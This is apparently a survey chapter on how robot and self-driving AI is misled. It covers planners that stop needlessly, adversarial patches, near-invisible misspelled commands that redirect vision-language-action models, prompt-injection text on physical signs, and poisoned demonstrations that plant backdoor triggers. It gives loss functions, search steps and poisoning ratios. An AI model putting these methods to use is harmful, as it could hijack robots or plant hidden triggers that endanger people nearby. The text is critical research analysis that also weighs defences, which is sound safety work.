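A real object can mislead a robot's software even when good sensors detect it correctly. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in the planning software of Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The attacker could add only ordinary objects or road users, such as boxes, parked bicycles or a following car, and could not block the road.

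One flaw came from safety margins. The planner added a margin to objects on both sides of the lane and then checked whether the remaining space was wide enough for the car. Suppose a lane is 3 metres wide, the car 2.1 metres and each margin 0.5 metres. If there are objects just outside both edges, the planner calculates that only 2 metres remain and treats a clear lane as blocked.

To find such flaws, Wan and colleagues wrote rules for when an added object should not change a driving decision. Their program, PlanFuzz, moved simulated objects around within those rules. It measured how close each arrangement came to changing the decision and used the closest ones to generate new arrangements. It found nine flaws across three planners, seven of which could stop a car permanently. One flaw was probably a programming mistake, and the other eight came from overcautious thresholds or assumptions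 about what other road users would do.

In one simulation, the car stopped about 10 metres before boxes at the side of a clear lane and had not moved after half an hour. For safety, Wan and colleagues drove a real car through a similar scene by hand and gave the recorded sensor data to Autoware's planner. The software detected both objects correctly but still returned a decision to stop in every frame. They suggest adjusting the margins to the car's speed, but warn that smaller margins could make driving less safe.

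### Robotaxis immobilized by people

Needless stops have since become a practical problem on public roads. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, Waymo operates more than 4,000 driverless cars in 15 US cities.

In Denver in autumn 2026, a man repeatedly pulled up in front of Waymo cars, surrounded them with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) explains that the cars treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter. The cameras detected the cones correctly, but there were no roadworks. Waymo told police of about 30 such incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it found no damage.

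A person can also stop a self-driving car by standing near it. In *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, Griffith describes an attacker in San Francisco who punched a car's windows and threatened to kill its three passengers. The car stayed where it was for about six minutes, which avoided hitting the attacker but left the passengers exposed. Waymo told them that it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby.

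### Fleets stopped by outages

Outages can stop many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and in traffic lanes. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo said the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. The company said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but according to GSMinfo, the support service could not keep up with the requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

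The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it may have counted stops rather than cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car can stop several times.

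In another mass stoppage, on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, according to a traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, attributes the event to a lost connection with the cloud service, which triggered a fallback that stopped the cars where they were, but it cites no technical investigation for this cause. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

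China suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months and had resumed them by July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Neither outage appears to have involved an attacker, but anyone who could interrupt a fleet's connection or flood its support staff with requests might cause similar stops without touching a car.

### When stopping is safe

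Engineers distinguish between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. Brakes or friction then bring the machine to rest.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop and removes power afterwards.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the motors powered.

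An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1, because motors that still have power could start moving again. A language model's selection of a "stop" function doesn't guarantee any particular category of stop. The controller might cut the power, hold the arm in place or merely cancel the next movement.

The choice matters when a robot is holding something. If a gripper needs power to keep its grip, a category 0 stop may make it drop a heavy part on someone. A gripper that closes by spring force holds on without power, but it may also hold on to a trapped hand. Engineers therefore have to decide separately what the arm and the gripper should do in a stop.

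In surgery, a motionless instrument can be dangerous because the patient still breathes and bleeds. If the instrument is holding a blood vessel closed, releasing the vessel could cause bleeding, while locking the instrument in place could tear tissue when the patient moves. It may be safer to maintain the grip, limit the force and let the surgical team withdraw the instrument by hand.

For automated vehicles, SAE International's standard J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or drive to the roadside to reach this state. "Minimal" is relative to what the car can still do. With failed brakes or blind sensors, a quick stop in the lane may be the best option, but a car that has lost only its remote connection can often still drive to a safer place.

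China's response to Wuhan centres on this distinction. According to 凤凰网, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 requires a car to respond reasonably with its own onboard systems when communication becomes unstable or remote help fails. This makes the car less dependent on the network, but its onboard software must still choose a good place to stop.

In November 2026, a Waymo car in San Diego stopped on light-rail tracks as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier (Mondo, *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*). Nobody was hurt. Staying on the tracks would have satisfied a rule to stop when uncertain, but it could have left the car in the path of a train.

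Making cars less likely to stop creates the opposite risk, that they drive on when they should stop. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall the same month over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic. In one incident, a car tried to pass a police vehicle that was deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo's cars have made both errors in floods. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and in November its cars stopped and blocked flooded intersections in San Francisco. It is unclear whether the software update from the May recall contributed to the November stops.

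## Redirecting a robot through what it sees or is told

An attacker who can alter what a robot sees or reads may make it fail at its task, perform a particular movement, or bring about an outcome the attacker chose. If the command is "put the bowl on the stove", the robot might miss the bowl (a failure), drift steadily to the left (a forced movement), or put the bowl on the plate (a chosen outcome). Only forced movements and chosen outcomes count as hijacking, although some papers also use the word for failure alone.

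Failure is by far the easiest result for an attacker to cause, since almost any large disturbance can spoil a grasp. Causing a specific outcome is harder, because the robot must reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and release in the right order.

### Patches and text suffixes

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimized to mislead a model that sees it. Taowen Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, developed early patches against OpenVLA. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains how two of them work. OpenVLA's action tokens stand for numbers, so a program can calculate how far a wrong token would move the arm. UADA pushes the tokens as far as possible from the correct ones, while UPA does this only for the three components that move the gripper through space.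 In simulation, the highest average failure rate was 100% for UADA and 89.7% for UPA. A third attack, TMA, was designed to force chosen values, such as zero, in parts of the action.

Later tests confirmed the failures but also showed that even a random patch makes the model fail more often. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports average failure rates on OpenVLA of 97.9% for UADA and 98.8% for UPA, compared with 49.5% for a random patch and 23.2% for no patch. A study that compares its patch only with a clean scene therefore overstates the effect of optimizing the patch.

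Newer patches need less knowledge of the target. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a single patch that works across models, tasks and viewpoints, including on physical robots. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* considers an attacker who computes a patch on a public model, then uses it against robots running versions of that model fine-tuned for tasks the attacker doesn't know. The visual features the model extracts from such a patch resemble those of part of a robot.

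Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, gained more precise control with text. They added a suffix to the instruction and optimized the suffix with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a white-box method that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The suffix made OpenVLA output a chosen low-level action and keep outputting it over many steps as the camera image changed.

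Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* that such persistence is still not enough to control the outcome. A suffix that always produces "move left" only takes the gripper to the left edge of its workspace. To get the bowl onto the plate, the altered text must produce different actions at different moments, in situations that result from the earlier actions it caused.

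### A command that still reads correctly

The attack by Puthumanaillam and colleagues changes a few characters of the instruction, for example by adding a letter to "stove". A person would still read "put the bowl on the stove", but the robot puts the bowl on the plate. The attacker supplies the altered instruction once, before the run starts, and the robot reuses it at every query. The attack doesn't change the model, the scene or the robot's software.

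An altered command counts as an attack only if it passes four checks, which together make it "command-preserving":

- It differs from the original by at most 12 character edits.
- It is readable and contains no junk strings.
- It does not mention the attacker's target, a synonym for it, or override language such as "ignore" and "instead".
- It still expresses the original task.

For the last check, a program corrects the spelling of the changed command and compares its verb, object, relation and destination with the original's. The original must also be the closest match in a list of known commands, and a language model must classify the two tasks as the same. "Put the bowl near the stove" fails because the relation has changed, and "put the bowl on the dish" fails because "dish" is another name for the plate.

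The constraint excludes trivial attacks, since a robot that obeys "put the bowl on the plate" is working properly. But it matters in practice only if a person or program inspects the text. An attacker who can replace the instruction after the last inspection can name the plate instead of using a misspelling.

The attack succeeds only if the run ends with the attacker's condition, On(bowl, plate), true and the original condition, On(bowl, stove), false. This is much stricter than counting task failures, as most patch studies do, because an arm that freezes or drops the bowl does not meet both conditions.

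### Searching with the robot in the loop

Puthumanaillam and colleagues use the robot's own model to search for a suitable text. For any camera image, they can compute the actions the model would output under the original command and under a direct command to reach the attacker's target. A promising text produces actions closer to those from the direct command. They use the direct command only during the search, not in the attack itself.

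Let d_t be the candidate's distance from the target actions and d_b its distance from the original actions, both divided by the distance between those two sets of actions. The main part of the score is

loss = max(0, d_t − d_b + 0.05)

A candidate with d_t = 0.2 and d_b = 0.9 has a loss of 0, while swapping the two values gives a loss of 0.75. Other terms favour small edits and closeness to the target actions.

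An altered text creates situations that images from a normal run don't show. The program therefore runs the best candidates from start to finish, in simulation or on the physical arm, and adds images from some of those runs to the set it uses to score the next candidates. Failed runs are useful too, because they show how the model behaves when the arm is off course. After a success, the program removes any unnecessary edits.

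These full runs improve the attack considerably. On LIBERO-Goal with π0.5, random edits that passed the four checks redirected the robot in 11.7% of episodes. The guided search without new images reached 79.3%, and the full method reached 95.1%. The result for random edits suggests that an ordinary typing error could occasionally send this robot to the wrong place.

The attacker has to query the same model and repeat the task many times, but doesn't need the model's parameters. The search can use gradients when they are available. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report an average of only 41.6 queries per success, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of the count. It includes the two preliminary runs, one under each command. If each run takes 100 movements, with five movements per query, those runs alone use 40 queries. Scoring 100 candidates on the resulting 40 images, with three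 samples each, would take 12,000 more. The attack therefore probably needs many more queries than reported.

### How small errors add up

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also prove a bound that relates how closely the actions match at each step to the final outcome. They compare a robot under the altered text with a reference robot that receives the direct command and reaches the target. Both robots start in the same state, and δₖ is the distance between their states after k queries. The mismatch εₖ is the difference between the action the altered text produces and the action the direct command would produce in the attacked robot's current state.

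The proof assumes that if two robots are δ apart and execute actions that differ by d, they end up at most L_s·δ + L_u·d apart. It also assumes that if the reference robot's state shifts by δ, its action changes by at most L*·δ.

The actions that the two robots execute can differ for two reasons: the altered text causes a mismatch εₖ, and the robots are in different states, which adds at most L*·δₖ. It follows that

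δₖ₊₁ ≤ L_s·δₖ + L_u·(εₖ + L*·δₖ) = α·δₖ + L_u·εₖ, where α = L_s + L_u·L*

Since δ₀ = 0, repeated substitution gives the bound after K queries:

δ_K ≤ L_u·(α^(K−1)·ε₀ + α^(K−2)·ε₁ + … + ε_(K−1))

If the gain L_u is 1, the growth factor α is 1.1 and the mismatch is 1 mm at every step, the bound is 1 mm after one step, 2.1 mm after two and 3.31 mm after three. After ten steps it is (1.1¹⁰ − 1)/0.1, or about 15.9 mm. By then the first error has grown by a factor of 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.36, while the last has not grown at all. The ten-step bound would be 10 mm with α = 1, and about 6.5 mm with α = 0.9, where the system dampens old errors.

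Suppose that an error of 1 mm in the robot's state shifts the bowl by at most 1 mm. If the reference run leaves the bowl at least 20 mm inside the region that counts as "on the plate", 15.9 mm of drift cannot prevent the attacker's outcome. If the bowl is only 10 mm inside, the attack may still succeed but is no longer guaranteed to. A similar margin must also separate the reference outcome from the stove.

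The bound explains why the search concentrates on the states that a text produces, but it reveals little about any particular robot. Contact breaks its assumptions, because a 1 mm difference can decide whether the gripper catches the bowl's rim or misses it, which leads to very different results. The factor of 2.36 is also a worst case, so real early errors may matter less. The bound grows with the number of steps when α is above 1, which fits the finding that all nine models were hardest to redirect on LIBERO-Long. This is weak support, because longer tasks also offer more chances for unrelated mistakes.

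### Results on nine models

The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Success with original command, % | Redirected by attack, % | Average characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2 | 97.5 | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9 | 96.8 | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8 | 94.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6 | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 91.8 | 3.7 |
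| Octo | 75.1 | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 5.4 |

Seven of the nine models exceed 90%, including some that output action tokens and some that output continuous values, so the weakness does not depend on one way of producing actions. VLA-0, which outputs its actions as ordinary text and averages several answers, was the most resistant. The experiment does not show whether either feature explains this.

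The attack rates cover only episodes in which the model completed the original task and also reached the attacker's target when directly told to. This is a sensible way to separate the attack's effect from the model's own failures, but it raises the percentages. OpenVLA reached the target in 69.4% of episodes when directly told to, so the attack could redirect it in at most about 64% of all episodes.

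The simulated results also measure whether the search can find a text that works in one fixed episode. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried up to 128 runs per episode, then tested the chosen text in the same episode, with the bowl in the same place. For models that start from random numbers, they also fixed the random seed. A text that works there might fail if the bowl were 3 cm to the left, so the figures don't measure the chance that a prepared text will work in a new scene.

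In π0.5, the attack seems to work through the internal signals for the misspelled destination. Restoring those signals to their normal values made the first actions stop resembling those for the attacker's target, while doing the same for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The misspelling splits "stove" into unfamiliar fragments, and the model then seems to act as if the instruction named another destination. This may be easier to achieve in LIBERO than in a real kitchen, because LIBERO's suites train a model on a small set of tasks and the wrong destination is often one the model already knows.

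### Trials on a physical arm

The hardware experiments used an SO-100, a small tabletop arm, with versions of π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 that the team had fine-tuned on 20 tasks. The team searched for the altered texts on the arm instead of transferring them from simulation. They then tested each text in 15 trials per task, and between trials an operator shifted the objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to about 15 degrees. These trials test reliability better than the simulation, because one text had to work from several starting positions.

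Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that the models did the original tasks reliably with normal commands, but that their success fell sharply with the altered ones. They used the same criterion for a redirection as in simulation. A person judged the final position from camera recordings without seeing the history of the search, and ambiguous positions did not count.

The training data may have made these robots unusually fragile. Each task had one standard wording, and the team deliberately added no variations, so the fine-tuning data contained no misspellings. Training on misspelled commands would be an obvious countermeasure, but the experiments did not include it.

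### Normalizing the instruction

Since the attack depends on small irregularities in the text, a program can try to remove them before the model reads the command. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five such defences with π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal. They used an adaptive attacker, which restarted its search against each defence to find texts that would get past it.

| Treatment of the command | Clean success retained, % | Redirected by attack, % |
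|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| Standardize Unicode characters | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Standardize spaces | 99.4 | 83.7 |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6 | 58.3 |
| Correct spelling | 96.9 | 31.8 |
| Replace with the closest known command | 94.2 | 7.4 |

Standardizing characters and spaces leaves most misspellings in place. A spelling corrector does much better, but a symbol in the middle of a word can split it into pieces the corrector doesn't recognize. Replacing the whole command is the strongest defence because the attacker's text never reaches the model.

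The paper attributes the remaining 7.4% to the program selecting the wrong known command, but this is puzzling. A text qualifies as an attack only if the original command is its closest match by a clear margin, on the same similarity score that the defence uses. The defended robot should therefore receive the original command, which had already worked in these episodes. The qualification check corrects spelling before comparing and the defence does not, which may explain part of the difference.

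The defence can also change the meaning of a legitimate request, which LIBERO hardly measures. In an example from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, a request to set a mug beside a plate becomes a command to put it on the plate, because the list has no command for placing one object beside another. A household robot would need a long list, and a longer list contains more commands that resemble one another. The program could ask the user to confirm when no command matches well, or show the selected command before the robot moves. Neither would help against a backdoor, where the trigger can be an ordinary word or object. Checks on the motion would also have trouble detecting this attack, because carrying a bowl to a plate is a safe movement.

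### Patches computed from the start of a run

Early patch attacks assumed that the attacker could record a whole run and optimize the patch on every image. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (2026), limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 images. The attacker has gray-box access, meaning they can query the model and use some of its internal information, including attention maps, which show how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. They cannot change the model or send commands to the robot.

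The program places the patch where the model's attention is strongest. It then designs a pattern that pulls attention away from the objects named in the instruction and steers the gripper in a direction that would bend its path sharply. Neither goal involves a particular destination, and the attack succeeds if the task fails, so it causes erratic motion rather than hijacking the robot in the sense used here.

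When the attacker had 30 images, OpenVLA failed in an average of 81.0% of runs. With ten images, the average was 58.7%. UADA, limited to the same 30 images, caused failure in about 59% of runs on average, far below the 97.9% that Yin and Zhang measured for it under their conditions. Restricting what the attacker can observe seems to weaken older attacks.

The baseline is unclear, however. The paper defines the attack success rate as one minus the task success rate, which would count failures unrelated to the patch. Yet UADA with ten images had an attack success rate of only 12.0% on LIBERO-Long, where OpenVLA failed in 46.2% of Yin and Zhang's runs without a patch. Either the paper's models were much better or its evaluation covered only runs that normally succeed.

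Timing is another difficulty. OpenVLA performs six actions per second. At that rate, 30 images take five seconds, and the longest run permitted in LIBERO-Spatial lasts about 37 seconds. The program needed 47 to 53 seconds on a powerful graphics card to compute a patch. A simulator can pause until the patch is ready, but a real robot would finish the task first. The method is more plausible for an attacker who watches the beginning of one run and puts up the patch before a later one.

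Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also printed an 18 by 18 cm patch and mounted it upright in the workspace of an industrial arm running OpenVLA. Success at putting a bottle in a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%, with 50 trials per task and condition. They ran no trials with a random printed pattern of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from optimizing the patch.

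Simple image processing hardly helped, even though the attacker had not adapted to it. JPEG compression reduced the average failure rate in simulation from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring reduced it to 80.2%.

### Training a model to look past a patch

Yin and Zhang present a stronger patch and a defence against it. Their attacker has white-box access to the model and designs a pattern that draws the attention the model uses to choose its actions, leaving less for the gripper and the object. The attacker optimizes the pattern over many random rotations, shifts and sizes so that it still works when it is printed and the view changes.

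In simulation, the patch raised the average failure rate from 23.2% to 100% for OpenVLA, from 3.2% to 97.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 14.5% to 62.6% for π0. Yin and Zhang call the mechanism "attention hijacking", but they too count any failed task as a success for the attacker.

The defence fine-tunes the part of the model that processes images. One copy of the model stays fixed and receives clean images, while a second copy receives the same images with a patch. Training pushes the second copy to produce visual features similar to the first copy's and to attend to the same places, both in single images and from one image to the next. The robot then runs only the second copy, so the defence adds no delay, unlike methods that clean each image before the model processes it.

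Yin and Zhang tested the defence against an adaptive attacker who recomputed the patch with full access to the defended image encoder. OpenVLA's failure rate fell from 100% to 25.9%, which is 2.6 points above the defended model's rate without a patch. With an older defence, which makes the overall image features resistant to patches, the model still failed 96.6% of the time against the new attack.

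This is the strongest result for a patch defence considered here, but the adaptive attack still targeted the attention patterns that the training protects. An attacker who optimized a new patch directly for wrong actions might get around the defence. Yin and Zhang mention patches that imitate objects named in the instruction as one possibility. They tested the defence only on OpenVLA in simulation, so its effect on flow-matching models is still unknown.

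Their physical experiment ran 2,000 trials on a tabletop arm, with 100 trials for each combination of five tasks and four conditions. The average success rate was 71.6% without a patch and 23.0% with one. With the patch present, the new defence raised the rate to 67.4% and the older one raised it to 40.6%. Like the other physical study, the experiment did not test a random printed patch. It also did not test the defended robot in a scene without a patch, so the evidence that the defence does not impair normal work comes from simulation.

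### Unsafe motion and written signs

A test that checks only the final state misses harm done along the way. *ANNIE* (2025) instead counts an attack as successful if it causes a safety violation. It classifies violations as critical, dangerous or risky using limits on speed, distance to people and collisions, and draws on international standards for robots that work near humans. Ma and colleagues describe it as the first systematic study to use such standards for this purpose.

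The accompanying attack, Annie-Attack, uses a separate model to break a longer harmful goal into changes to individual camera images. Because each image is altered separately, the attacker needs access to the video stream and could not use a fixed printed patch. On a benchmark of nine scenarios with 2,400 sequences of video and actions, the attack succeeded more than half the time in every category. The attacker chooses a kind of harm but not necessarily the final arrangement of objects, so the attack falls between making the robot fail and making it produce a chosen outcome. It is also the most relevant to safety engineers, because an arm moving fast near someone's face is much more dangerous than a missed bowl.

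Text in the scene can redirect a robot without any hidden pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading instructions on signs where a camera would see them. The signs target vision-language models that interpret a scene and make decisions, like the planners in the slowdown and false-alarm experiments. At the time of the attack, the attacker needs only a place to put the sign, not access to the user's command or the robot's software. In advance, a program searches through possible words, collects promising ones and has another model turn them into complete signs.

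Burbano and colleagues tested their signs on four systems: a drone looking for an emergency landing site, a self-driving car, a drone following an object, and a real robotic vehicle. They report that the signs consistently outperformed earlier attacks. The attack is a physical form of prompt injection, in which a model follows content it was only meant to examine as if it were an instruction. When the sign determines the landing site or the object to follow, the attacker chooses the outcome rather than just making the task fail.

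Correcting the user's command does nothing against such a sign, because the command was never altered. A car's model also can't be told to ignore all writing, since cars must obey some signs. But official road signs, unlike speech in a home, form a fixed list. A car could accept only signs on that list, much as the strongest text defence accepts only known commands, but it would still obey a well-made copy of a real sign in the wrong place.

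## Hidden triggers planted during training

An attacker plants a backdoor by training a model to respond to a trigger with a particular behaviour, whereas a patch or a misspelled instruction has to mislead a model that otherwise works properly. The trigger can be an object on the counter, a word in the instruction or the arm's starting pose. Bühler and Schutera's arm, which froze at a trigger word, had a simple backdoor. Other backdoors make a robot drop what it is holding or carry out a different task.

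### How a model learns a trigger

VLA developers usually train robots by imitation. Each demonstration pairs camera images and an instruction with the actions of a successful run, and training adjusts the model's parameters until it outputs similar actions. Suppose an attacker adds demonstrations in which there is a blue cup on the counter and the arm puts it on the plate, even though the instruction is "put the bowl on the stove". The model can fit both these and the normal demonstrations only if its actions depend on the cup. The added demonstrations don't train it to depart from the user's task when the cup is absent, so ordinary tests reveal little about the attack.

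If a share ρ of the training examples contains the trigger, ordinary training minimizes

(1 − ρ)·L_clean + ρ·L_trigger

where L_clean and L_trigger are the model's average errors on the two groups. At ρ = 0.01, the clean examples have 99 times the weight of the others. The attacker can strengthen the backdoor with more demonstrations, but this often makes the robot worse at its normal tasks and gives a reviewer more chances to notice something odd.

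The clean success rate is the share of runs without the trigger in which the robot completes the user's task. A stealthy backdoor keeps this rate close to that of a model trained only on clean data. The target success rate is the share of runs with the trigger in which the robot completes the attacker's task. Many papers instead report how often the trigger makes the user's task fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier attack, GoBA, on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Goal. The user's task failed in 94.2% of the triggered runs, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

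### From disruption to a substitute task

The main attacks differ in how much behaviour they plant.

| Attack | Planted behaviour | Trigger in the experiments described here |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The arm abandons the task, with no particular alternative. | A white patch in the image |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens at the wrong moment. | The word "carefully" together with a red dot in the image |
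| SilentDrift | The arm gradually drifts off course as it nears an object. | A red dot in the image |
| GoBA | The arm picks up and moves an object the user did not ask for. | A physical object |
| BackdoorVLA | The arm completes a whole substitute task. | A physical object together with added text |

*TMT* (2026), which presents a backdoor detector, re-created three backdoor attacks, BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA, on LIBERO-Long. The backdoored models completed the user's task in 94–95% of runs without the trigger and in at most 0.4% with it. These rates don't show how much the attacks differ in their consequences. BadVLA causes erratic motion. DropVLA needs only one wrong action, which is harmless if the gripper is empty but dangerous if the robot is holding a knife over someone's hand. GoBA has to control a whole sequence of actions. In a demonstration on a physical arm, the instruction was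 to put a carrot in a pot, but with an eggplant in view the arm picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace.

### Drift inside an action chunk

SilentDrift takes advantage of the stretch between one camera image and the next. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, consider models that output chunks of small displacements. If the backdoor adds an error δᵢ to each displacement, the gripper's position after K actions is off by

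δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_(K−1)

An error of 1 mm per action adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 actions. The total is smaller if the robot executes only part of the chunk. For example, OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions in simulation, so the error would total 8 mm.

The attacker in this case only contributes data and doesn't need access to the model. Xu and colleagues added one altered demonstration per task, about 2% of the total, and placed the trigger only in the frames where the gripper approaches the object. A small model called VLA-Adapter then succeeded in 95.3% of runs without the trigger across the four LIBERO suites. The attack success rate, defined as the relative loss of task success, was 93.2%, so the robot still completed the user's task in about 6.5% of triggered runs. This rate doesn't measure where the gripper ended up.

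The attack success rate rose substantially when the model output chunks of four actions per query instead of one action, and longer chunks produced a smaller further increase. This supports the explanation that the robot cannot correct its course within a chunk. But a new image between chunks may not help much, because the backdoored model can output more drift if the trigger is still visible.

The evidence for stealth is weaker. Xu and colleagues introduce the error along a smooth curve so that software monitoring speed and acceleration won't detect a jolt. But they add the curve to the displacements rather than the position, so the unwanted motion is fastest at the end of the attack and can stop abruptly there. They also give the drift's magnitude as 0.3 metres, twice the distance at which it begins, which is hard to reconcile with a "near-miss". They support the claim of stealth with video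 frames and a plotted path rather than measured detection rates.

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) tried SilentDrift on smolVLA with 2% altered data, and the attack's success rate was 0%. They conclude that this was too little altered data for the model to learn the backdoor. Another possible reason is the action space. The smolVLA arm in the freezing experiment used absolute joint positions, where an error in one command does not carry over to the next.

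### A substitute task from five demonstrations

Huang and colleagues tried to plant a complete task with very little data. In LIBERO-Spatial, they replaced five of 500 demonstrations, or 1%, with runs in which the arm put a cup on a plate. The cup was both the trigger and the object to be moved. A run counted as a target success only if the arm grasped, lifted and released the cup, and the cup then stayed on the plate for 12 consecutive simulation steps.

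In this suite, OpenVLA-OFT reached a target success rate of 86.4% and a clean success rate of 95.2%. The table gives averages over all four suites, some of which use other objects and destinations. The last column shows the better result of GoBA and a version of BackdoorVLA; Huang and colleagues re-ran both with 1% of the data altered.

| Model | Clean success without backdoor, % | Clean success with backdoor, % | Target success, % | Target success of best earlier attack, % |
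|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 10.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 17.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 91.1 | 78.3 | 17.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 93.2 | 80.3 | 16.6 |

The mean target success rate over the four models is 78.2%. The rates without a backdoor come from other papers, whose test conditions may differ, so the loss of three to four points in clean success is approximate. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task more often than the user's, but the attacker chose one short task, while the user's tasks include the long sequences of LIBERO-Long.

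The method has two stages. In the first, the model stays fixed while a program adjusts the cup's surface pattern, size and position in rendered images to draw the model's attention and bring its actions closer to those of the substitute task. In the second, the program trains two small sets of extra parameters, known as LoRA adapters. Clean demonstrations change only one set and altered demonstrations only the other, which keeps the clean ones from overriding the few altered ones. A correction limits the damage to normal performance, and the program then merges both sets into the model. In ordinary training, the two kinds of demonstration pulled the shared parameters in conflicting directions in 68% of comparisons. The new method reduced this to 38%.

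Huang and colleagues also examined where the weaker attacks fail. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot nearly always approached the cup under every attack. With GoBA, almost half of all runs failed between lifting the cup and releasing it, and with BackdoorVLA, 45% failed between the release and a stable placement. Drawing the arm to an object is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor can control the outcome.

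On a physical arm running π0.5, trained on 200 clean and two altered demonstrations for each of four tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered runs and failed the user's task in 72. Even without the trigger, it completed the user's task in only 48 of 80 runs. The paper gives no results for a clean model with the extra cup in view, so some of the 72 failures may have been unrelated to the backdoor. The robot is much less likely to have put the cup on the plate by accident, so the 46 runs in which it completed the attacker's task are better evidence that the backdoor worked.

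### What the 1% measures

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who has white-box access and changes the fine-tuning procedure as well as the data. The attack sends clean and altered demonstrations to different parameters, so whoever runs the training has to know which are which. Someone who only contributes to a shared dataset can't arrange that, because the developer will train on the whole dataset in the same way. They did not test that kind of attacker, so the low percentage doesn't show that someone could take over every robot trained on a shared dataset by uploading a few bad demonstrations.

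An attacker who runs the training has less reason to poison only 1% of the data, since nobody else needs to see it. The limit still has some value, because higher shares tend to reduce clean success and every demonstration takes work to record. But results under this limit show how well the method learns from a few examples, not how much of a public dataset someone would have to corrupt.

Tests of the separate stages come closer to answering that question. On OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Spatial, the target success rate was 20.4% with the original cup and the full training method, and 68.8% with the optimized cup and a single ordinary adapter. Clean success in the second test was 89.2%. The 68.8% figure is more relevant because a contributor could perhaps design the cup on a public copy of the model and leave the training to the developer. It probably still overstates what that attacker would achieve,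 because the experimenters chose the training settings and may have kept the extra training goals that direct attention to the cup.

GoBA and BackdoorVLA, which use a fixed trigger and ordinary training, reached only 7.6% and 14.8% in the same suite. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because GoBA and BackdoorVLA started from general OpenVLA weights with untrained components for outputting actions, while the new method started from a later checkpoint, "Clean-150k".

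The experiment best fits the case of a company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger. Some further training on clean data would not make the model safe. After 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the target success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and clean success dropped by five points. Compressing or blurring the camera images had a similar effect.

### Trigger words in a robot's planner

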